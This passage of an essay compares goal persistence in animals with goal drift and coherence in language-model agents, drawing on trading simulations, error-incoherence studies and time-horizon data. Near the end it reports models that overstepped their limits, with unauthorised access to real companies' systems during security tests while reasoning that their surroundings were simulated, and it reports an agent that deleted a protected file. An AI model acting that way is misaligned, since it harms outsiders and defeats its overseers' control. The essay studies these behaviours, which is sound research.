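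Parrots do much better at waiting. Great apes, corvids and parrots all tolerate longer delays than most other animals, whereas marmosets, tamarins, chickens and pigeons usually take the immediate reward. This ranking fits the animals' reputations for intelligence better than the cylinder scores do, except that cuttlefish also wait well. But the results depend on the reward, so a single task can't measure a corvid's general ability to wait. Hillemann and colleagues found in 2014 that ravens and carrion crows would wait for better food but not for more of the same food.

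The A-not-B results are no clearer. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025) reanalyses MacLean's data and reports that only monkeys and apes did better than chance, and that brain size predicted success among them but not among other mammals. However, the test for birds used only three species, too few to show that birds in general lack the ability. MacLean's team also gave each animal only one trial. In a separate study that Kabadayi and colleagues cite, New Caledonian crows did better after training in following the movements of human hands. Some animals may therefore search in the wrong place because they haven't followed the food, rather than because they can't resist an old habit.

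### What does the tube measure?

*The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2017) traces such tasks back to the early twentieth century. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler thought detours were a good test of intelligence because an animal must move away from a goal to reach it. On this view, the open end of the tube is a subgoal.

Beran objects that the cylinder task doesn't measure self-control, because the animal never chooses between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. It only has to stop an unhelpful movement, which he calls *motor self-regulation*. *Planning and inhibition in corvids* (Kabadayi, 2017) explains that researchers still disagree about whether this ability and delay of gratification depend on the same brain processes. The parrots' results suggest that an animal can be good at one and poor at the other.

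The task may also measure things other than motor self-regulation. An animal that has never seen transparent plastic may not know that the plastic will block its reach. The parrots had seen plastic panels every day for two months, and some had explored them with their beaks, but they still improved during the test. The great green macaws were almost perfect from about the sixth trial. An average over ten trials therefore partly measures how fast an animal learns. Once it has learned, the task may no longer require any restraint. In marmosets, reducing serotonin in the front of the brain made the animals worse at detours while they were learning them but not afterwards.

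Success also depends on whether an animal applies what it learned with the opaque tube to the transparent one. In another marmoset experiment, damage to one brain region made it hard for the animals to hold back from reaching, while damage to a different region made it hard for them to transfer the detour from an opaque box to a transparent one. The ravens' perfect scores could come from good restraint, good transfer or both.

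Exploration is also a problem, because touching the tube counts as an error even if the animal isn't reaching for the food. The parrot researchers rescored the trials, counting only touches directed towards the food as errors.

| Species | Correct, counting every touch as an error | Correct, counting only touches towards the food |
|---|---|---|
| Great green macaw | 59% | 77% |
| Blue-throated macaw | 51% | 67% |
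| African grey parrot | 34% | 35% |
| Blue-headed macaw | 33% | 36% |
| All parrots | 45% | 57% |

Exploration explains some of the gap between parrots and corvids, but not most of it. Age may explain more, since all the African greys and blue-headed macaws were about a year old, and young ravens have trouble with the same task until they are about ten weeks old. Individual birds also varied widely around the averages, and two of the blue-throated macaws made no errors.

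Even the ranking of the great apes changes with the apparatus. Orangutans did better than chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas in a task with two swing doors, where pushing the door nearer the food knocked the food out of reach. The researchers attributed this partly to less competition for food within orangutan groups. If they are right, a species can become good at holding back because of how it lives rather than because it is more intelligent overall.

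### Spiders and wasps

Jumping spiders hunt by sight and often have to take an indirect route to their prey. In the experiments that Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath review, a spider could see a target on top of a tower that was too far away to jump to. It had to turn away and choose between two poles, only one of which led to the tower, and it couldn't see the target while it walked. The spiders were often highly successful, and some experiments gave each spider only one trial.

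Some researchers conclude that the spider plans a route and remembers the goal. Others think it gets there step by step, through visual scanning and simple responses to what lies ahead. Robots have solved a similar task without a map or a record of where the goal was. In an experiment modelled on one with chicks, a robot detected a goal behind a barrier and then had to turn away and enter one of four compartments, two of which led to the goal. Twenty-two of 24 robots chose correctly, about as well as the chicks. A correct choice out of sight of the goal is therefore not enough to prove that an animal remembers it, though the experiment doesn't show how spiders find their way.

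Digger wasps manage an even longer project. A female *Ammophila* digs a nest, leaves a paralysed caterpillar and an egg in it, and brings more caterpillars as the larva grows. She often looks after several nests at different stages. In 1941 the biologist Gerard Baerends showed that she visits a nest in the morning without bringing prey, and that what she finds there determines how much food she brings that day. When he removed caterpillars before this visit, she brought more, and when he added some, she brought fewer. Changes he made after the visit did not affect how much she brought that day.

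More recent field experiments by Jeremy Field and colleagues suggest that a mother can keep track of up to nine nests. She usually feeds her young in order of age and adjusts the order if one dies. This is impressive goal-holding by most standards, because she keeps several unfinished tasks going for days, interrupts one to work on another, and stops supplying a nest that no longer needs food.

A narrow specialist can apparently hold a goal without much general competence, at least through disruptions that its ancestors regularly met. Larvae grow at different rates and some die, so natural selection could favour a wasp that checks on them. Nests don't normally lose their food just after an inspection, and Baerends's wasps were not prepared for that. An animal with more general competence might notice such a change whenever it happened. General competence may therefore matter more for adjusting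 to unfamiliar changes than for keeping a familiar goal.

### When the test of competence is also a test of goal-holding

People often call crows intelligent because they solve metatool problems. If we also use those problems as evidence that crows hold goals well, we count the same success twice, which doesn't show that intelligent animals hold goals well. The choice of problem matters too, since the crow that got a perfect score on one metatool problem failed the next.

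The correlations within species are less affected by this problem, because researchers measured waiting separately from the other abilities. Some overlap remains because reversal learning, which was one of the jays' five intelligence tests and the cuttlefish's only learning test, rewards an animal for giving up an old response. *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees* explains that a test of memory, attention or inhibition usually also measures the other abilities to some degree. Its remedy is to use several different-looking tests for each ability, and the study used three for each.

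Another problem with comparing species is that MacLean's study related performance on the two tasks to brain size, diet and social life but did not measure competence independently. Brain size is a poor substitute, as the corvids show. We can't use the cylinder scores either, because they are what competence is supposed to explain.

Researchers have also mostly looked for the link between waiting and intelligence in animals they already considered clever. Schnell and colleagues acknowledge that the link has so far been found only in species with advanced cognitive abilities. Without similar studies of pigeons or chickens, we don't know whether it is limited to clever species or common among animals.

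A fairer test would measure competence using single-step problems without waiting or temptation, such as remembering where food is. It would then measure goal-holding by changing the task partway through.

### Waiting and knowing when to stop

Nearly all of this evidence concerns persistence, and an animal can persist for too long. The jays often waited for about as long as they ever did and then gave up, so they wasted that time. Schnell and colleagues suggest that the birds couldn't predict how long the delay would last. If a jay could predict the delay, it would take the cheese immediately whenever the wait was going to be too long, so it might look less patient.

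The jays' task, like the cuttlefish's, did include a simple check on subordination, using control trials in which the better food never became available. The jays took the lesser food on these trials, except for Jaylo after she lost interest in bread. But the birds differed too little to show whether the more competent ones were better at recognising when waiting was useless.

Some of the older detour experiments come closer to testing subordination. A roundabout path is useful only while the direct one is closed, so an animal that follows it to reach the food should abandon it when a shortcut opens. In Edward Thorndike's experiments, published in 1911, chickens that had used a detour 75 to 80 times tended to ignore a shortcut. Dogs also tend to keep to a practised detour, especially if they learned it by watching a person. Conversely, dogs that had got used to a shortcut made worse detours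 after it closed, while dingoes adapted well. These studies show that practice can make an animal less responsive to changes in the task, but they don't compare flexibility with an independent measure of competence.

The evidence therefore supports only a limited relation between competence and holding goals. Chimpanzees and jays that do better on other cognitive tests also tend to persist longer for a better reward, at least in tasks that people have taught them. The cuttlefish results fit this pattern but are weak evidence for it. Across species, competence does not reliably predict persistence, and nobody has shown that more competent individuals of any of these species are quicker to drop a subgoal because of their competence once it stops being useful. A competent animal might notice sooner that circumstances had changed, but it might also have learned the original routine faster and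 formed a stronger habit before the change.

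## Do more capable AI agents keep to their goals?

A *language-model agent* is a language model, a program that produces text, combined with software that lets it act. This software, called a *harness*, shows the model its situation. The model writes an action, such as running a search or buying shares, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to a record. The model then reads the record and writes its next action.

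The agent usually receives its goal as text too. A developer puts it in the *system prompt*, a set of instructions at the start of the record, and users may add requests later. A crow gets hungry even when nothing reminds it of meat, but an agent's goal may be two sentences at the start of a record as long as a novel.

*Goal coherence* is the degree to which an agent's behaviour over time and across subtasks serves one consistent set of goals. *Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. As with animals, failing a task doesn't prove that an agent lost its goal, because it may just lack the skill. A better model also doesn't always make a better agent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can finish more than the model does.

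### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available shares fell into two groups, so an agent could not serve both goals at once. They tested four models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the less capable Claude 3.5 Haiku, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and the less capable GPT-4o mini.

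In one experiment, news reports and investor emails pushed the agent towards the other goal for 30 simulated quarters, but the agent received no instruction to change goals. The researchers measured drift by comparing its spending with that in an undisturbed run. If the agent put 80% of its budget into the right shares when undisturbed and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift and 1 means complete drift.

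When the prompt only stated the goal, agents with the profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents with the emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The more capable models did not keep to their goals better. With the profit goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while the two less capable models scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

A firmer prompt told the agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other one. This reduced drift in every case and made the most difference to the two more capable models. Some of their drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a loose instruction. A human manager told to maximise profits might still respond to investors who complained about pollution. Arike and colleagues also noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness or to avoiding harm, which developers train models to value.

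### Returning from a subgoal

A second experiment by Arike and colleagues comes closer to testing subordination. The agent's overall goal was low emissions, but the prompt told it to pursue profit as an intermediate step until the fund met a target. It then had to notice that the fund had met the target, sell the high-emission shares and go back to investing for low emissions. An agent that kept investing for profit would resemble the crow that keeps fetching stones for an empty box. The researchers call this *intrinsification*, when a system adopts a means as a permanent goal.

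The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, which produced more than 90,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). All four agents drifted more after longer profit phases, even with the firmer prompt, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, and it kept slightly too many of its old shares only in the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. When asked at the end what its goal was, GPT-4o mini usually named one closer to profit, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

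Agents were worse at undoing earlier choices than at making new ones. After a long profit phase, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right shares but kept more and more of the wrong ones.

The more capable models did better in this experiment, but it is an easy test of subordination. The prompt told the agent when to switch, so an agent could pass by following a two-part instruction without working out whether profit still served the overall goal. A harder test would make profit useless partway through, with no mention of this possibility in the prompt, and measure whether the agent stopped pursuing it.

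### Why the agents drifted

Arike and colleagues tested whether agents drift from their goal simply because the record grows. When they replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, most agents drifted much less, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause.

The researchers then kept the length the same and replaced the agent's past replies with nonsense. The agents became more likely to continue the nonsense as the number of examples grew, and those that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to continue it most. This suggests that agents drift because they continue the pattern of their earlier actions. That would make sense, because language models first learn by predicting how a text continues, and another purchase made for profit is a likely continuation of a record full of them. However, most of the correlations were not statistically significant,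 and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also each took over a record that the other had produced. GPT-4o mini then drifted less, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the wrong shares for the first time.

### Drift that one agent passes to another

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the trading simulation again with newer models, mainly from 2025. They set profit as the goal and applied pressure for 30 quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted again, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B hardly drifted.

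The researchers then gave the newer models a record in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from the goal for 30 quarters, and had them manage the fund for the next ten. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash moved even further from the goal. *Reasoning* models, which write out intermediate steps before they act, resisted the drift better. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but did not pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered.

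Taking over another model's record was harder still when the goal changed partway through, from low emissions to profit. Working from their own records, the newer models consistently switched goals at the right time, although Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the new goal imperfectly. When they took over from GPT-4o mini after a 32-quarter first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but did not sell the old shares, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku had done.

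Some of this may come from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated explicitly that the agent had to use its whole budget, including the money already in shares. An agent could keep its old shares because it misread the instruction as covering only new purchases, which would be a different failure from abandoning its goal.

Capability doesn't consistently predict the results either. GPT-5 mini, a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-5, recovered from inherited drift more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Differences in training probably matter too. Obedience to the system prompt doesn't explain the pattern, because Menon and colleagues found that models could resist drift well and still side with a user who directly contradicted the prompt.

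In a second simulation, the agents ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room. Their instructions were to put insured patients first, but messages from the administration and the deaths of critical patients pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to the assigned rule, and most returned to it after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Inherited drift therefore depends on the task, though the researchers ran each condition only five times. A low drift score also isn't always desirable, since few people would want an agent to keep to such a rule.

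### Do failures follow a consistent goal?

An agent that fails could be steadily pursuing the wrong goal, or it could be doing something different each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to tell these apart by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

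Error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

Suppose an agent should put exactly $100 million into low-emission shares, and we let it try four times. The table shows five invented agents.

| Agent | Amounts invested ($ million) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 80, 80, 80 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| B | 70, 90, 70, 90 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 0.2 |
| C | 80, 120, 80, 120 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 1 |
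| D | 99, 101, 99, 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |

Agent A behaves as if its goal were $80 million. Agent B has the same average as Agent A, but each attempt is $10 million away from that average. Its bias² is (100 − 80)² = 400 and its variance is 10² = 100, so variance makes up 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2 of their sum. Agent C is right on average but misses by a lot each time, in no consistent direction.

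Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all available by summer 2025. The tasks included software repairs and questions about science, general knowledge and safety. For the software repairs, they compared which automated tests each attempt passed. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

On every task, error-incoherence grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could have explained this. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. Errors were less consistent in the long attempts, though accuracy was similar. This doesn't prove that length causes inconsistency, because an agent that makes a mistake early may need many more steps as a result.

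The effect of a model's size was less clear. On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent. On the hardest ones, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, although that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger ones got closer to the target, but their consistent error shrank faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the error that remained.

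Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They could reduce variance by averaging many attempts, but they note that this is impractical when an agent cannot undo its actions in the world.

#### The nearly faultless model

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critic objects that a model with tiny errors can score as highly incoherent. Agent D in the table is almost perfect, yet it has an incoherence score of 1, the same as Agent C. Agent E always invests nothing and scores as perfectly coherent. The critic therefore sees no reason to expect a very capable system with a high incoherence score to be bad at pursuing goals that people don't share.

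The critic also argues that the paper emphasised the less typical results on size, since larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. For example, error-incoherence in Google's Gemma 3 models fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

The researchers partly agreed. They said "coherence" was a confusing name because they had studied only one meaning of it, how consistent errors are across separate attempts, and that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The revised paper calls the measure "error-incoherence" throughout. One of them disagreed about the nearly faultless model, arguing that high variance would still be better because any bad behaviour would be less likely to be the same across copies of the model and over time.

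That reply is fair, but the score has to be read together with the size of the error. The score also doesn't measure whether an agent kept its goal during a single attempt. If GPT-4o mini failed in every run to switch back from pursuing profit, its error-incoherence would be low because its errors were consistent, even though it had lost its goal. An agent that pursued the right goal in every run but made a mistake in a different place each time would have high error-incoherence.

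### Where long tasks go wrong

Finding out what goes wrong within a run requires reading its record. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by agents built on 2025 models, namely GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models. The agents used websites, operating systems and databases, or controlled a simulated robot. The researchers made tasks longer by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. Success declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply, and the sharp drop came after far fewer additions in some domains than in others.

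An agent's success rate can drop as tasks get longer even if the agent never loses its goal. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it will finish a ten-step task about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. The kinds of failure are better evidence of whether an agent kept its goal than its success rate.

Wang and colleagues sorted failures into seven types and report that planning and memory failures came to dominate as tasks got longer. Deleting a backup before the data has finished moving is an example of a planning failure. Memory failures include cases where early information has dropped out of the record and cases where an instruction is still in the record but no longer affects what the agent does. One agent was told to leave sensitive system files alone but later wrote and ran a script that deleted one.

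That last kind is the closest to losing a goal, but it was probably not the usual reason for failure, since memory failures and false assumptions together accounted for 27.5% of the total. The main breakdown is by domain, not task length, so it supports the claim about longer tasks only indirectly. A language model did most of the sorting. It agreed well with a human on 40 runs, but two human experts agreed with each other less well, so the boundaries between the types are not sharp.

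Wang and colleagues conclude that bigger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and that agents need better methods for planning and memory. Since then, however, agents have become able to finish much longer tasks.

### How long a task can agents finish now?

The evaluation organisation METR measures this with the *50% time horizon*, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task that an agent has a predicted 50% chance of completing. Length here is the time a human expert would need, so the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

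METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

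The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that equal multiples of time are not equally hard. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

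OpenAI's figures for its own research staff also show improvement. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. People also still help keep agents on task. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks on which OpenAI's agents spent four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

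All this is good evidence that newer agents are more persistent. METR excludes tasks that split easily into independent pieces, and its example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems. An agent can't finish a week of such work if it gets absorbed in the first repair and never returns to the larger task.

A longer time horizon is weaker evidence that agents hold goals better for their level of skill. It could come from fewer mistakes per step, better recovery from mistakes or a firmer hold on the goal, and the measure doesn't distinguish between them. We had the same difficulty with crows, whose success at metatool problems counts as evidence of both intelligence and goal-holding. The goals in these tasks also stay fixed, and in most tasks a program can check whether the agent has succeeded. Agents do worse when success is a matter of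 judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

### Agents that held on too firmly

A longer horizon also does not show whether an agent treats its task as subordinate to the purpose people had in setting it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. One incident involved Claude Mythos 5, another involved Claude Opus 4.7, and the other two involved an internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information in what the prompt described as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet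 accessible.

The runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models worked only on the exercise, although some tried to stop, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. The models would have scored very well on a test of goal drift.

They neglected the wider constraint against harming outsiders. Anthropic identified two problems: recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could do harm, and biased reasoning, in which it interprets the evidence in whatever way allows it to continue. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear signs that they were real. When the researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

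The exercise was useful to Anthropic only as a safe way to measure the models' skills. By breaking into a stranger's system to solve it, the models kept pursuing the task but defeated its purpose. However, the prompts did not specify which systems were off limits, so the models had to infer the constraint. Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

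This tendency has not grown with every new model. In a simulated version of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such an action only after stating that the situation was simulated, which was true this time, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower rate implies for real systems.

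## Does the pattern in animals tell us what to expect of AI?

Tests of AI agents cover only a few years of models, so people trying to predict how later models will behave also reason from what long tasks require and how animals behave. Two such arguments reach opposite conclusions.

The *long-task argument* starts from what success requires:

1. A long task has many steps that are useful only because they lead to the final outcome.
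2. Circumstances change during a long task, so some steps stop being useful before the agent has finished them.
3. An agent that carries on with useless steps will usually fail.
4. So an agent that succeeds at longer tasks must be better at keeping its subgoals subordinate.
5. Developers are building agents that succeed at longer and longer tasks.
6. So the goal coherence of AI agents will grow with their capability.

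The *hot mess argument*, which the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein put forward in 2023, starts from creatures and machines that already exist:

1. People judge cleverer animals to be less coherent than simpler ones, and they judge organisations and AI models in the same way.
2. These judgements are roughly right.
3. The same relation will hold for machines much cleverer than today's.
4. So cleverer machines will be less coherent.

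Sohl-Dickstein was responding to a familiar story in which a company tells a powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible and the AI covers the Earth in factories. He argued that this outcome would require a machine far more coherent than any human or institution. If smarter machines are less coherent, their failures should look more like industrial accidents.

### Ranking oak trees, ants and GPT-3

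To test his idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people he knew. All had doctorates or were working towards them, and all had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in total.

Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One of the five had also drawn up the list of organisms. The six were asked to judge how well a single fixed *utility function* (a score for every possible outcome) could explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the rankers his hypothesis, and he shuffled the starting order for each ranker.

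He averaged the rankings and found that higher intelligence went with lower coherence among living creatures, among organisations and among AI models. The rankers also judged AI models to be far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence. One critic looked at the well-known people separately and saw little sign of the trend among them.

The rankers largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that the trend was larger than the standard errors, but he said the disagreement should make us suspicious of what the question had measured. A standard error shows how much the average might vary by chance, so it can't reveal a misunderstanding that most of the rankers share.

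He called the survey a pilot experiment and its results suggestive, since they were the subjective judgements of a small group of people with similar backgrounds. He also accepted that the trend might reverse at some level of intelligence, because a very clever system could examine its own behaviour and make it more consistent.

The intelligence rankings had problems too. Only two of the five rankers placed GPT-3, a language model from 2020, above an oak tree. They were also told to ignore how effectively an entity uses its intelligence, so the survey left out much of what the long-task argument is about.

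### Is a clever animal incoherent or just hard to understand?

Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, and only seem less so because we understand fewer of the things they do. The crow Uék, for example, carried sticks to other parts of her aviary. Someone who saw only the metatool task might think she kept losing track of the food, but she may have wanted the sticks as toys.

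Simple organisms can seem coherent because a simple description covers everything they do. One critic imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. People call the tree coherent, yet it won't pull the lever even when it needs water. Similarly, a crow that had only learned a chain of steps would look perfectly goal-directed until someone emptied the box that held its reward. People who ranked animals by coherence while picturing them in their usual surroundings had no such test, so they may have mistaken predictability for coherence.

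Other critics argued that a clever animal may have more goals, and more ways of pursuing each one. A jay might hide nuts, chase off a rival and then look for water, all for good reasons. A single utility function can include food, safety and water, but a ranker looking for one obvious aim would probably give the jay a low score.

The choice of entities may have created part of the trend. Suppose intelligence and coherence are unrelated among 400 organisations: 100 have both, 100 have only intelligence, 100 have only coherence and 100 have neither. If the 100 with neither never become well known and so are left out, the correlation among the other 300 is −0.5. The critic who raised this problem thought it applied to the organisations but not to the animals and plants, which don't need achievements to be well known.

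Several replies accept the trend but reject the reassurance Sohl-Dickstein drew from it. He had suggested that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. An entity with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only half has an effectiveness of 50. The second is less coherent but more than five times as effective. As examples, critics pointed out that the US Congress, which the rankers put near the bottom for coherence, still passes laws that people have to obey, and that people routinely kill amoebas with bleach, usually without thinking about them.

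### Developers keep the agents that finish

One critic used the same multiplication to defend the long-task argument. The critic argued that developers who train an AI to do useful work select for intelligence multiplied by coherence, because a clever but scattered agent doesn't get the work done. Such an agent would lose customers to a more coherent one and might not even survive training.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes how this selection already works. A training process can run many copies of a model, keep those whose actions earn a reward and drop the rest. After release, customers give their next job to the agent that completed the last one. Agents will therefore probably keep getting better at finishing long tasks, whatever the relation between intelligence and coherence in animals.

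However, selecting for finishing tasks isn't quite the same as selecting for subordination. *Alignment by Socialization* also considers a *sandbox*, an artificial environment in which an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. Completing the task always earns a reward there, even when a person would rather the agent stopped. The third premise of the long-task argument is therefore true only of steps that don't help the agent get a good score. An agent trained this way may learn to drop a failed repair and try another, but it has no reason to learn to drop the whole task when it no longer serves anyone.

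### Natural selection and training

The hot mess argument also assumes that whatever makes clever animals more or less coherent will affect machines in the same way. The processes that produce animals and AI agents do have something in common. *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection* (McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues, 2026) treats selection as a learning process in which a population gains information about its environment as the types well adapted to it become more common.

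Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found a closer connection. They studied *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training process makes the better-rewarded ones more likely in future. They showed that the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population, also describes how traits spread through a model's behaviour:

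Change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω × Δs)

Here s is how strongly an attempt shows the trait, and ω is the attempt's probability after a round of training divided by its probability before. The covariance, Cov(ω, s), is positive if attempts that show the trait tend to become more likely. The last term is an average that accounts for changes in an attempt's own trait score. It is zero for a trait that we can read directly from the model's output.

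Suppose that an agent rereads the user's goal before each step in 40% of its attempts. If a round of training makes those attempts 1.3 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely, the share that include rereading becomes 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52. The increase, 0.52 − 0.40 = 0.12, is the covariance. Rereading can spread without being rewarded itself, as long as it is more common in successful attempts. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*. Ignoring warnings would spread the same way if attempts that ignored warnings succeeded more often.

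They tested the equation on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions. Each training question came with a hint that might be wrong, and only correct answers earned a reward. The equation closely predicted how much wrong hints influenced the model as training went on.

This is good evidence that the equation works for training, but not that animals and AI agents will end up with the same traits. The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it applies to almost any process that makes some things more common than others. Which traits become more common depends on which ones correlate with success.

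Those traits are likely to differ between animals and AI agents. A wild crow has to feed itself, avoid predators and raise young, so probing an empty tube takes time away from its other needs. A developer can score an agent on one task at a time, and harm outside the task doesn't lower the score unless the developer includes it. Natural selection may therefore discourage useless persistence more broadly than training does.

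Sohl-Dickstein thought natural selection might explain why his rankers considered living creatures more coherent than AI models of similar intelligence. Greater intelligence lasts in a species only if the animals use it to survive and reproduce. But he noted that selection doesn't always favour coherence, since competition for mates can produce wasteful features such as the fiddler crab's enormous claw. If natural selection did make animals more coherent, we have reason to doubt that a trend among animals would carry over to machines.

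### Hunger and instructions

An animal doesn't work out how each action will affect its number of descendants. Page (2026) argues in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology* that this calculation would be far too demanding for any nervous system. Rigoli gave much the same reason why animals value reliable waypoints for their own sake. What an animal wants at a given moment depends on its body, and hunger, thirst and fear can each interrupt the others.

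Bodily needs are one of the main reasons a clever animal can look inconsistent. An AI agent with an instructed goal has none, so it can work on a repair for ten hours without getting hungry. It can still face conflicts, though. A user may contradict the developer, a message may appeal to values the model learned in training, or the agent may continue the pattern of its earlier actions, as in the experiments on goal drift.

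An agent's instructions are also easier to change than a rat's appetite. Balleine's rats had to taste the sugar again before they cut back on the first action in their sequence, whereas a developer can tell an agent in one sentence that the final goal has changed. That should make it easier for the agent to revalue its earlier steps, but several of the agents in the trading simulation bought the right shares after such a change and still failed to sell the wrong ones.

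### Learning from human text

A crow has to learn most of what it knows about sticks and stones from its own experience. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, including many descriptions of people who pursue a goal, meet an obstacle and change their plans. It doesn't need thousands of lucky attempts to discover that a key opens a door. We therefore can't infer much about how a language model learns a long task from calculations that make chaining look slow for a naive animal.

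Human writing also describes people who forget their goal or become obsessed with a detail. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes a model's motivations as high-level features that the model uses to simulate personas, or characters, without claiming that the model feels any desire. If that is right, the same model could pursue different goals depending on which character it is simulating. Nothing in the experiments on crows or apes corresponds to this.

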